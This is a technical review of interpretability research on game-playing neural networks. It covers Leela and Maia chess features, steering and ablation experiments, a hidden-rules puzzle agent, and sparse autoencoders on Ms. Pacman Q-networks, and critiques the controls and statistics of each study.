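White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when the queen moves to h7. Three Lorsa features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry information from d3 to h7. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for random features. Cutting the link in all three lowers the probability of checkmate by only about 5 percentage points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the information is spread over many features, so removing a few has little effect.

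The larger drop, to 0.7%, comes from a steering strength of −2, which removes each feature and then adds an equal amount of its opposite. This may push the activations into a state that no real position produces. A push of the same size in an unrelated direction would show how much of the drop comes from the bishop features' meaning.

The second finding concerns Black's rook on f7, which cannot defend h7 because Black's knight on g7 is in the way. The feature for squares that an opponent's rook defends is active on g7 and not on h7, as its label predicts. Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, and the checkmate became much less likely. On h7, a later feature for a knight blocking a rook's protection stopped activating, and the feature labelled as a checkmate by the queen weakened by 31.5%. This is good evidence for the rook label, which predicted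 the direction of the change and some of the features involved.

### The pawn on g2

The third finding supports its label most clearly, but its explanation is the most doubtful. Ablating the "own pawn" feature on g2 has almost the same effect as removing the pawn from the board. The probability of fxg7+ falls to 1.2% with the ablation and 0.26% without the pawn, and the probability of Qxd7 falls below 1% in both cases. In this position at least, the feature is BT4's main representation of that pawn.

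Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 misses the checkmate because it gives too much weight to defence. The g2 pawn protects White's queen on h3. When they ablate the pawn feature, a queen-exchange feature on h3 falls by 37%, and the strength of that feature correlates at 0.52 with whether the queen is protected. In their account, BT4 treats the queen as safe while the pawn is there and is less likely to move it. A second feature, for checks by an opponent's queen or rook, disappears from g2 and becomes active on g7, which makes the pawn capture look risky.

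Direct tests of these steps show only small effects. Pushing the queen-exchange feature past zero raises the checkmate's probability by 3.62 percentage points, compared with about 62 points for ablating the pawn feature. Copying the check feature to g7 lowers the probability of fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%, while ablating the pawn feature lowers it by almost 35 points. Most of the pawn feature's effect must occur through other paths or depend on several features changing together.

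The pawn seems to matter mainly because it makes fxg7+ and Qxd7 attractive, and less because it suppresses the checkmate. All other moves have a combined probability of 9.3% before the ablation and 7.9% after it. Relative to those moves, the ablation makes the checkmate about four times as likely, fxg7+ about 25 times less likely and Qxd7 about 80 times less likely.

There is better evidence for a bias towards safety in the older Leela network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output ranks another move higher. Reducing the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats recovered the right move in 71.7% of these puzzles. Jenner and colleagues' tests still found look-ahead in these puzzles, so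 a feature can correctly represent a future checkmate without making the network play it.

The Qxh7+ position only partly resembles these puzzles. In 68.3% of them, the network replaces the right move with a quiet one, whereas fxg7+ is a capture that gives check. Reading BT4's preferred move at each layer in this position would show whether the network ever ranks the checkmate first.

### What the interventions leave open

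The tests best support simple labels, such as "own pawn" and "an opponent's rook defends this square". Of the tactic features, Lin and colleagues directly change only the one for checks by an opponent's queen or rook, and the effect is small. The checkmate feature weakens when they change the rook feature, but they do not ablate the checkmate feature itself to see whether Qxh7+ becomes less likely. The queen-exchange feature on h3 is not among the 21 with published precision and recall.

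The study also lacks comparisons with related but incorrect labels. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) shows why these matter, using a different chess network. Changing activations along a direction for pins altered the network's evaluation of positions, as expected if the label were right, but a direction for a broader idea, a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen, had a larger effect at the same strength. The recommended move rarely changed. For BT4, a useful comparison would be to copy a feature for a bishop's or knight's defence to h7. If that lowered the probability of checkmate as much as the rook feature did, "this square is defended" might be a better label.

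Lin and colleagues use the labels to interpret several other positions, but do not test them there with comparable interventions. One position has the same moves as Jenner and colleagues' example, a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook's checkmate from h4. Features for rook attacks are active on h4, and Lorsa features carry information from there to g6. This fits the earlier evidence and suggests that the information on h4 concerns the rook. In another position, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. The pathway includes the opening of a file for a rook and a future queen check, but not how White's knights work together.

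### Rival moves use mostly different features

Across multiple positions, Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for BT4's first choice with the 100 for its second. They divided the number of shared features by the number of different features across both sets. If 13 are shared, the two sets contain 187 different features, and the overlap is 13/187, or 7%. The last column gives the approximate number of shared features for each average overlap.

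| Positions | Average overlap | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| First choice leads by 80 points or more | 1.63% | 3 |
| First choice leads by 20 points or less | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves have the same source square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | 0.3 |

Lin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as evidence that BT4 works on different moves in parallel. Ablating a feature also affects later features in its own pathway much more than those in the rival pathway, with average effects of 67.1% and 1.8% when the first choice leads by at least 80 points. Cruz found similar evidence in the older network. In puzzles with two good lines, disturbing the squares important to one line often made the network choose the other.

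The overlap figures may exaggerate the separation. Lin and colleagues identify each feature in a pathway by its square, so a target-square feature active on both g7 and h7 would apparently count as two features. Moves to different squares would then have a low overlap even if BT4 processed them the same way. Counting each feature only once, wherever it is active, could test this.

The lowest overlap figure may also be too low, because some of the features selected for the second move may have little to do with it. When the first choice leads by at least 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues prefer moves above 25% for their detailed analyses, because noise affects smaller probabilities more.

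### Why people still write the labels

Lin and colleagues report that language models still struggle to produce reliable interpretations of these features, even with structured input that gives the position, the squares where a feature is active and, for Lorsa features, the squares that contribute most. They suggest that agents might do better, and that many features are easier to understand as part of a pathway than on their own.

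They don't name the language models or give any scores, so the cause of the failure is unclear. The models might have misread the boards, or understood them but written labels that were too broad. The 21 hand-written rules could help to show which. A language model could write its own rule for each of these features, and a program could compare the two rules on new positions. Results from He and colleagues suggest that Lorsa is not the obstacle, since automated labelling worked about as well on its features as on other features when the input was text.

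No later study seems to have solved this problem by early December 2026. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) came closest in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. They connected a language model with 3 billion parameters to BT5, another Leela network. They first trained only the connecting layers and some new word representations, using questions that a program can answer, such as which pieces can give check. After further training on written explanations, the model had a playing strength of 1782, compared with 514 for a version that received a written list of the pieces instead of Leela's activations. A language model can therefore learn to get useful information from Leela's activations.

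Bhaskar and colleagues' model might be able to label features, although they do not use it for this. One could add a feature's direction to Leela's activations and ask the model what has changed on the board, much as *SAEVerbalizer* adds directions to a language model's own activations. However, after seven more rounds of training, the model reached a strength of 2697, but another language model rated its descriptions of ideas such as forks and pins only 2.76 out of 5 for correctness. Tactical labels would depend on its ability to describe these ideas correctly. The model also chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of positions with several good moves, so we cannot treat its explanations as descriptions of Leela's choices.

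Lin and colleagues also call for a systematic taxonomy of features, to establish how many types there are, whether the types have clear boundaries, and which properties make a feature harder to interpret. This also appears not to have been done yet, since the eight categories for BT4 come from a small, hand-picked set.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Two labels describe squares that a piece controls, but the one for squares a player's bishop can reach counts as piece movement, and the one for squares an opponent's rook defends counts as spatial relations. One tactical label, for taking a pawn to give check or attack a queen, could equally count as a capture. A better test would have several people independently sort randomly chosen features from every layer, with an option for features that fit no category. Their rate of agreement would show how clear the boundaries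 are, and the leftover features would show what the eight categories miss.

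## Maia: features and human playing strength

Unlike Leela, the Maia networks imitate human players, including their mistakes. The first version, from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), had nine separate networks for ratings from 1100 to 1900, and their predictions were not very consistent with one another. One network might predict that players at its level would find the right move, while the next network up predicted that slightly better players would blunder.

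Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) found that in about 27% of positions, the probability their single network, Maia-2, gave to the correct move rose steadily with the rating, compared with 1% for the older networks. In about 22% of positions, Maia-2 predicts a weaker move up to a certain rating and the best move at every rating above it. The board and the network's weights stay the same, so only the rating can cause this switch. Researchers can therefore look inside the network for what separates a weak player's choice from a strong player's.

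### Labels for Maia-3's features

Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on an earlier checkpoint of Maia-3. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can help reproduce the output of later layers as well as its own. Theirs has 8,192 features and covers only layers 3 and 4 of eight, counting from 0. They did not have enough computing power to cover every layer, and these two had looked the most interpretable in early tests.

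Lin and colleagues had picked Leela features that were interpretable, but Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 in each layer. The order of the features is arbitrary, so this is close to a random sample. The published annotations cover 38 features, of which 31 have a label, six are "not interpretable" and one is only partly interpretable. The labels include:

- a square from which the player's knight could give check
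- an opponent's knight pinned by the player's bishop
- an opponent's king in danger of checkmate on the back rank
- a square that pawns of both sides control (two features have nearly this same label)
- either a rook in the corner or a possible move by a centre pawn

A feature with the last label may mix two concepts or still lack the right description. Overall, 82% of the sampled features have a label. Because the sample is so small, the true share in these two layers could be from about two-thirds to nine-tenths.

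Monroe and colleagues write that many features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins. Two of the 38 annotations mention a pin and none mentions a fork. The absence of forks could be chance. If 5% of all features, or about 400, were for forks, a sample of 38 would include none of them one time in seven. The choice of layers may also matter. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?* reports that Maia-3's output begins to favour knight forks after the attention part of block 5, which comes after the transcoder's two layers.

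Monroe and colleagues wrote the labels themselves, using the positions that activate each feature most strongly, drawn from the same games as the transcoder's training data. They report no precision or recall, and they did not steer or ablate any features. A program could easily test some of the labels, as Lin and colleagues did for Leela, but "a bishop on a strong diagonal" would need a more exact definition first.

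The main unknown is what the weaker activations represent. Monroe and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.90 without defining it. If it means that features are inactive on 90% of squares, a feature is active on an average of about six of the 64 squares per board. A narrow label such as "an opponent's rook giving check" might then describe only a small part of its feature's activity, unless a few very common features account for most activations.

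None of the labels mentions a typical mistake or a playing strength. To find features that depend on the rating, one could give Maia-3 the same board at several ratings and see which features change. Monroe and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Positions where the rating decides the move

*Playing Dumb*, by Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, compares Maia-2's moves at different ratings. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but switches to the best move as the rating rises. They count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

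They also wrote code for 172 concepts, board-state properties like those for Chess-GPT. Of these, 128 are threats on particular squares, such as the player having a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, open files and danger to the king.

If Maia-2, set to a low rating, leaves a piece on e5 to be captured, either its activations do not represent the threat, or they do but the threat has too little influence on the move. Jiao and colleagues tested the first explanation with linear probes. The probes' accuracy averaged 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

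This stability results partly from Maia-2's design. A convolutional network processes the board before the rating has any influence. The rating then affects attention in two further blocks, which add to the existing activations instead of replacing them. Any threat the convolutional network detects is therefore likely to remain readable at every rating.

Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from Maia-2 at higher ratings, whereas simple facts, such as whether the player has two bishops, were equally easy to read at all ratings. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* also reports that many concepts become easier to read as the imitated player gets stronger. The 172 concepts in *Playing Dumb* all describe the current board, so its flat results do not show that Maia-2 judges positions or plans equally well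 at every rating.

### Amplifying the features for a concept

To test the second explanation, Jiao and colleagues tried to make the represented concepts count for more. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the MLP output of Maia-2's second block, averaged over the block's eight tokens. Each feature therefore has one strength for the whole position. The procedure then has four steps:

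1. For each concept, a program takes equal numbers of positions with and without it and ranks the features by AUROC.
2. The program multiplies the strengths of the best features by a factor $\alpha$, so that $\tilde{f}_i = \alpha f_i$. It uses between one and 20 features and a factor between 2 and 20.
3. The decoder turns the new strengths into activations, which replace the original ones, and Maia-2 chooses a move.
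4. The program picks the number of features and the factor that give the most best moves on training positions, separately for each concept and rating. It then measures the results on held-out positions.

As a control, Jiao and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen features. In a separate experiment, they left the activations unchanged and retrained only Maia-2's output layer, once for each concept.

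The tests cover 71 concepts. In every test position the concept is present, the best move deals with it, and the blunder at the lowest rating does not. The last two rows of the table cover only the ratings at which the unchanged network misses the best move.

| | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move, below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
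| Best move, 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| Best move, 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Blunders | 52.5% | 47.3% | 32.1% | 8.0% |
| Moves that ignore the concept | 93.7% | 83.8% | 48.6% | 4.1% |

Amplifying the concept features helped most at low ratings, where Maia-2 had the most room to improve. This steering does not make Maia-2 a stronger player, because a program first has to identify a concept that the best move deals with. Jiao and colleagues also do not report how the same steering affects Maia-2's play in positions it already handles well at low ratings.

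### What the random features control for

Without the control, the rise from 14.4% to 42.7% would be hard to interpret. In the lowest rating category, Maia-2 is wrong in all of these positions by definition, so any disturbance that changes its move can only help. Steering also replaces the original activations with the autoencoder's imperfect copy, which alone could change the move. Steering with random features is subject to both effects but adds only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 28.3 for the concept features.

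The random-feature control is weaker than it looks, because multiplying an inactive feature by 20 leaves it at zero. The concept features were ranked by how well their activity matches the concept, so they are likely to be active in the test positions, while a random feature is usually inactive. If 100 of the 16,384 features are active in a typical position, a random set of 20 would include an active feature in only about one position in nine. In the other eight, the control would only replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The experiment may therefore compare a large change in feature activity with almost no change, and Jiao and colleagues do not report the size of either.

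The same problem can arise with ablation. *REINS* (2026), a study of refusals in language models, uses a control that sets randomly chosen features to zero, but setting a feature to zero has no effect if it is already zero.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a stricter control, comparing feature directions in language models with random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount. Suppressing three features together filled 7 of 72 answers with placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. A similar control for Maia-2 would choose random features from those active in each position and scale them until they changed the activations as much as the concept features do.

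### The concept or a general push?

Even a well-matched random control could not rule out that the concept features push Maia-2 towards stronger play in general, because random features would be unlikely to do the same. Karvonen produced such an effect in another chess model by deriving a direction for player skill and adding it to the activations, which raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

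The share of moves that ignore the concept fell by almost half. This seems to support the concept labels, but a general improvement in play would also lower the share, because the best move deals with the concept in every test position.

Jiao and colleagues ran a better test on the retrained output layers, using positions selected for other concepts. At ratings of 1200 and above, these layers did worse on average than the unchanged network, so retraining did not produce a generally stronger player. Jiao and colleagues do not report the same test for the features, which would mean amplifying the features for one concept, such as a threat to e5, in positions where a different concept matters.

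A more direct test would use positions where the concept is present but the best move does not respond to it. For example, the player's knight might be under attack when the player can give checkmate. If the features mainly represent the threat, amplifying them should make Maia-2 save the knight and miss the checkmate. If they improve play in general, Maia-2 should find the checkmate more often.

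Multiplying a feature's activation by a large factor adds some uncertainty about what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe a feature whose strongest examples suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer". When they strengthened it, the language model stopped giving disclaimers and sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher. A chess feature could likewise correspond to a threat at its normal strength and have a different effect at 20 times that strength.

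### Knowledge that Maia-2 does not use

Jiao and colleagues conclude that Maia-2 still represents these concepts when imitating weak players but uses them differently. The evidence supports this for simple facts about the board. Probes can detect the threats at every rating, and amplifying features that are already active is often enough to change the move. Steering hardly changed how well probes could detect the concepts, raising their accuracy by an average of 0.86 percentage points.

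It is less clear that Maia-2 also computes the best move at low ratings. The strongest evidence that it does is the 82.8% accuracy of the retrained output layers. These layers receive the same activations as the original one, so the activations must contain enough information to choose the best move in most test positions. But the layers were retrained on positions where the right move always deals with the concept. They may have learned a new rule, such as "move the attacked piece", instead of recovering a choice that Maia-2 had already computed. Their poor results on other concepts are consistent with such a narrow rule.

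Layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. They did not need low-rating activations to do this, but they could have learned the same narrow rule. This objection applies less to steering because steering doesn't train any weights to choose moves.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) suggests that the rating also changes which parts of Maia-3 most affect its move scores. Litman studied a version with 23 million parameters and 128 attention heads. He ablated each head at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500 and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. He then averaged the heads' layer numbers, giving more weight to heads with larger effects.

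This average moved deeper into the network as the rating rose. The shift was 0.88 layers for knight moves that fork the king and queen, and between 0.52 and 0.55 layers for similar forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. Blunders also shifted by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, even though most became much less likely at higher ratings. The shift therefore doesn't simply reflect growing confidence in good moves.

For knight forks, one head in layer 2 had roughly the same effect at every rating. As the rating rose, the effects of one head in layer 5 and another in layer 7 grew four- to eightfold, until they accounted for about 30% of the total. The layer 5 head seems to connect squares that are a knight's move apart. At high ratings, the model therefore appears to use specialised processing that has little influence at low ratings.

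This is compatible with the results for Maia-2, because a network could represent the attacked pieces at every rating but rely on a detailed calculation of the fork only when imitating strong players. The two networks also differ in design. Maia-3 receives the ratings together with the board, so the ratings can affect every layer.

Litman suggests using transcoders or sparse autoencoders to find out whether the network represents a fork as more than a check combined with an attack on the queen. Monroe and colleagues' transcoder stops at layer 4, before either of the two heads that grow with the rating. A transcoder for the later layers, tested on the same boards at different ratings, could show whether a knight-fork feature is missing at a rating of 700 or is active but has little effect on the move.

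## Small agents trained by reinforcement learning

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the Game of Hidden Rules, a puzzle in which the player has to discover a secret rule by trial and error. They wrote down the whole winning strategy in advance, then looked for features that matched each part of it. This was possible because the game is very simple, whereas nobody can list everything that a strong chess network ought to represent.

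### A game with two possible rules

The board holds nine pieces of various shapes and colours. The player puts each piece into one of four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects the move. A rejected piece stays on the board. In this version only shape matters, and one of two rules applies for the whole game:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
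| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules disagree about every shape, so a player who knows both can identify the right one with a single move. If the game accepts a triangle in bucket 2, rule 2 applies, and if it rejects the move, rule 1 does. The best strategy is to guess a rule and switch after a rejection. The guess is wrong half the time, so the player averages half a rejected move per game, or about 0.056 per piece.

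The agent is a transformer with six layers and 256 activations per token. It receives the current board and up to eight earlier rounds, including rejected moves. (The agents in the same group's earlier study, *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2025), received only their recent successful moves.) The agent selects a piece by its two coordinates, then chooses a bucket.

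Tan and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate a program's moves. Afterwards, it nearly always picked a square with a piece on it, but it matched the program's bucket only 57.6% of the time. It must therefore have learned to use feedback mostly during the next stage, 10,000 games of reinforcement learning. The agent never receives the name of the rule, and its weights stay fixed during the analysed games, so any switch must come from the record of earlier moves.

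In the published examples, the agent starts with rule 2 and switches to rule 1 after a rejection. Tan and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative and do not report how often the trained agent makes a mistake.

### An autoencoder that also predicts the action

The autoencoder works on the agent's activations at the points where it chooses a coordinate or a bucket. Its loss has an extra term:

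$$L = \lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $\hat{h}$ its reconstruction and $z$ the list of feature strengths. The vector $\ell$ contains the agent's scores for its possible actions, and $G$ is a linear layer used to predict those scores from the features. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

The extra term rewards features that reveal the agent's action, so it may be the reason the autoencoder has action features. The term can't add information, because the encoder receives only the agent's activations, but it can affect which information gets clear features of its own. Without it, the autoencoder might spread the choice of bucket over many features or lose part of it. However, the agent's output layer has to compute the bucket from these same activations, so ordinary training might have produced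 bucket features too. Training again with $\alpha$ set to zero would show whether the term is responsible, but Tan and colleagues do not report such a run.

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, show that the training target can change the features an autoencoder learns even when the information stays the same. A network's output layer amplifies some directions in its activations more than others. In artificial data with known features, Xiao and Wilson amplified one direction 100 times as much as another. An autoencoder trained on the amplified data recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.91 without the amplification. When they constructed the true features in the amplified space instead, training on the amplified data worked better.

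Xiao and Wilson also studied small networks that play a bargaining game and Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes, but they did not label any features. Removing the amplification before training raised the share of variance recovered in the action scores from 88% to 91% for bargaining and from 77% to 86% for Goofspiel. Better reconstruction did not make the features more useful for steering. In Goofspiel, a group of learned directions raised the agent's bids less than the best of eight random dictionaries did. The researchers also built action features into these autoencoders by including one fixed direction for every action.

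### Matching features to concepts

Tan and colleagues chose eight concepts in advance: the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent can select. A program can identify which concepts apply to each decision, so no person or language model has to write labels. The program calculates each feature's precision for each concept, then adds the feature to a concept's group if that precision reaches a set threshold, such as 0.8.

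Recall is measured for the group of features rather than for a single feature. It is the share of decisions with the concept in which at least one feature in the group is active. Group precision is the share of decisions with at least one active feature from the group in which the concept is present.

A group of features can have much lower precision than each feature in it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the agent makes 1,000 decisions and chooses bucket 2 in 250 of them. Five features are each active in 200 of those 250 decisions and in 50 of the others, so each has a precision of 80% and is included in the group. If each feature is inactive in a different 50 of the bucket-2 decisions, together they cover all 250, and the group's recall is 100%. But if each feature's 50 errors are also different, the group is active in 250 decisions where the agent chose another bucket, so its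 precision is 250 out of 500, or 50%.

Pooling therefore adds up the features' errors along with their successes. With enough features, a group could be active in every decision and still have perfect recall.

### Perfect recall for buckets

The program repeats the calculation for thresholds from 0.30 to 0.98 and plots recall against the threshold. The area under this curve, scaled to a maximum of 1, is the study's main measure. The table gives averages over the four concepts of each kind. The last column is the F1 score calculated from the two columns before it.

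| Concepts | Area under the recall curve | Group recall at 0.8 | Group precision at 0.8 | F1 at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 | 0.75 |
| Buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 | 0.68 |

Buckets look much better than shapes on the main measure but slightly worse on F1. The bucket groups are active in every decision that involves their bucket, but almost half of the decisions in which they are active involve a different bucket.

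Tan and colleagues do not report how common each concept is, but the average base rate is 25% for both shapes and buckets, because every decision involves exactly one of four shapes and one of four buckets. A group that was always active would have a precision of 25% and an F1 of 0.40. The real groups do better, with precision about twice the base rate for buckets and nearly three times the base rate for shapes.

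A stricter comparison for buckets is a group of features that detects only shapes. Bucket 0 takes circles under rule 1 and squares under rule 2, so a group active for every circle and every square would catch all the bucket-0 decisions. About half of its activations would be correct if the shapes and rules are equally common. The published figures for buckets are almost exactly the same. The individual features must contain more information than shape alone, since a pure circle detector would have a precision of only about 50% for any bucket and would not reach the threshold, but pooling the features loses that advantage.

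The area of 1.000 suggests that better groups exist, because recall must stay close to 100% even when every feature is required to have a precision of nearly 98%. A group chosen that strictly might make far fewer errors, but Tan and colleagues report group precision only at a threshold of 0.8, so the published figures don't show whether it does.

Rare features could also inflate recall, because they can reach the precision threshold by luck, as in Chess-GPT. The autoencoder has thousands of features, since one published feature is numbered 8720, and the test uses only 10,000 samples. Tan and colleagues do not say whether they chose the groups on one set of samples and measured recall on another, as Karvonen and colleagues did.

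Pooling several features into one score can hide redundancy. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) treats one feature per concept as the ideal, and a pooled score cannot show whether an autoencoder comes close to it. Reporting the size of each group and the F1 of its best single feature would help.

### A first guess and a confirmed rule

Some individual features match one step of the agent's strategy. One is active at the start of a game when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. These moves are right only under rule 2, so they succeed about half the time, as expected of a guess. Feature 8720 is active when the agent puts a square in bucket 2, which is right under rule 1, and these moves consistently succeed. Tan and colleagues interpret the first feature as the agent trying out a rule and the second as the agent acting on the correct one.

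The high success rate of feature 8720 is weaker evidence than it seems that the feature represents "rule 1 is confirmed". If the agent always tries rule 2 first, it puts squares in bucket 2 only after a rejection has shown that rule 1 applies. Every such move would then succeed even if the feature represented just "square to bucket 2".

The circle feature is more informative about the strategy. In games where rule 2 applies, the agent should keep putting circles in bucket 1 after its first move, and those later moves always succeed. If the feature were as active on these later moves as on the first, its success rate would be well above half. It therefore seems to distinguish guesses from moves the agent can be sure of, at least among the 64 strongest activations that Tan and colleagues examined.

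The feature might still represent "first move of the game" instead of "the rule is unknown". To test this, one could force the agent to start by putting a circle in bucket 2, which is wrong under both rules. After the rejection, the rule would still be unknown, but the next move would no longer be the first. One could also use a decision tree like Zhang's for Othello to test whether a feature depends on the feedback or only on the chosen shape and bucket.

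Both features also belong to two groups, because "circle to bucket 1" precisely matches both circles and bucket 1. A single feature could therefore explain why Tan and colleagues see the triangle group and the bucket-2 group become active together before a rejected move. They report no steering or ablation. Removing the circle feature before the first move would test whether the agent then guesses differently.

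### Features in a Ms. Pacman player

DuPlessie (2026), in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, trained sparse autoencoders on deep Q-networks that play Ms. Pacman, an Atari game about collecting dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A deep Q-network estimates the total future reward of each action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. The Ms. Pacman network receives a single image of the screen and chooses among nine joystick positions. It has fewer than 880,000 parameters and learned from 20,000 games.

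The autoencoder has 2,048 features for a layer of 512 neurons and keeps the 50 strongest on each frame. DuPlessie labelled features by hand, looking at the frames that activate them most and at how they affect the choice of action:

- Feature 748 is strongest when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up. It favours moving up or left.
- Feature 63 has two uses. It usually favours moving towards a power-up in the top-right corner, but sometimes it favours turning right where this may let the player eat a ghost.
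- In an earlier paper on one network, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, feature 55 is active when the player moves left along the bottom of the maze. It discourages turning back.
- In the same network, feature 1410 is active when the player is losing its last life, when no action can affect the score any more.

These labels are plausible, but DuPlessie did not measure their precision or recall. Feature 748 is active on 8% of frames, which seems too often for a label that describes leaving one corner after one event, so its weaker activations probably include other situations. DuPlessie takes feature 1410 as a sign that the network learned a concept that does not help its score. But the death animation looks different from normal play, so an untrained network might have a similar feature.

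### Why so many features are dead

Between 70% and 85% of the features in these autoencoders were never active in 2,500 test games. DuPlessie found this puzzling in the case of feature 63, because an autoencoder with so many unused features could have had a separate feature for each of the two uses.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) suggests why features die and stay dead. A dead feature's encoder weights receive no training signal, so the feature can't simply move to where it would be useful. Many features are dead before training begins. If the average activation vector is far from zero, features that point away from it get a large negative value on every input. Other features get positive values but never rank among the $K$ strongest.

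Simon and colleagues measure this offset as $\gamma$, the length of the average activation vector divided by the typical variation around it. For an autoencoder with $n$ features, the share that is dead at the start is roughly

$$\Phi\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t$ is the point on it that a share $K/n$ of values exceed, and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. DuPlessie's settings give $t = 1.97$. With $\gamma = 4$, about 82% of the features would be dead before training.

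Training revives many such features, and DuPlessie doesn't report $\gamma$, so this calculation only shows that the offset could matter. The offset is a plausible cause of dead features here because the Ms. Pacman network uses ReLU, which pushes the average activation away from zero. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of features initially dead because of the offset. Starting the autoencoder's own offset at the average activation prevented most of these deaths.

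### Dead features and playing strength

DuPlessie trained 24 networks, each with its own autoencoder. The networks' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points. Those with a moderate number of live features tended to score higher than those with very few or very many. A quadratic curve fitted to the 24 points accounts for about a third of the variance in scores ($R^2 = 0.33$, $p = 0.015$). After adjustment for the number of terms in the curve, $R^2$ is 0.27.

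In a 2025 talk, *Characterizing Interpretable Features of Reinforcement Learning Models*, DuPlessie said that the best networks had about 400 to 550 live features and suggested that this might be the "true" or "optimal" number for the game. DuPlessie also listed other possibilities, including that the autoencoders had failed to generalise.

The $p$ value supports some relation between the two numbers in these networks, but it doesn't show that the relation is curved, because the test compares the curve with no relation, not with a straight line. If DuPlessie chose a quadratic after seeing the points, the evidence is also weaker than the $p$ value suggests. Each network has only one autoencoder, so nobody knows how much the count would change if DuPlessie trained a second one on the same network.

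Even a reliable correlation would not show that a certain number of features makes a network play well. A weak player may lose early and reach fewer parts of the game, which would leave more features inactive in its test games. Testing every network on the same frames would remove this difference. The offset $\gamma$ may also vary between networks.

A third factor in training could affect both the number of inactive neurons and the game score. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) describes a change to training that spreads activations more evenly in all directions. Across ten Atari games, this change reduced the number of inactive neurons and raised scores.

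Results from other Atari agents make it less likely that each game has a "true" number of features. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents whose image-processing layers kept their random starting weights. In Pong, these agents used between 1 and 11 of the 64 neurons in the next layer, while agents with trainable image layers used 55 to 64. The number of active neurons in a single game depends heavily on how the agent was built. Removing the active neurons reduced Norton's agents to random play, so those neurons were necessary. DuPlessie's count does not test whether all the live features matter.

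DuPlessie suggests that live-feature counts could help measure how effective a network is. For Ms. Pacman, the score already measures this more directly, and counting the features requires thousands of games anyway. The count would be more useful if it showed something the score does not, such as how well a network will play in an unfamiliar maze. One could test whether the network has a true number of features by training autoencoders with 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 features on it, with the offset removed. If about 450 features stayed live each time, that number would more likely be a property of the network than of the autoencoder.

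## How to tell a correct label from a coincidence

The label "the player to move is in check" fitted Chess-GPT's check features in every normal game record, but it was slightly wrong because the features depended on the "+" written after the move. A label based only on a feature's strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones, which usually far outnumber them. Two facts about a position may occur together so often that either would fit the examples. A label may also be much broader or narrower than the feature. Even an accurate label may describe something the network never had to learn, because an untrained network also preserves some of the structure of its input.

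*SAEExplainer* gives two examples from a language model. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is about web development in general, but texts written to fit that label do not activate the feature at all. The feature responds to a narrower subject, the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia labels another feature "third-person singular verbs", but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits because "Hates" is such a verb, but it is far too broad.

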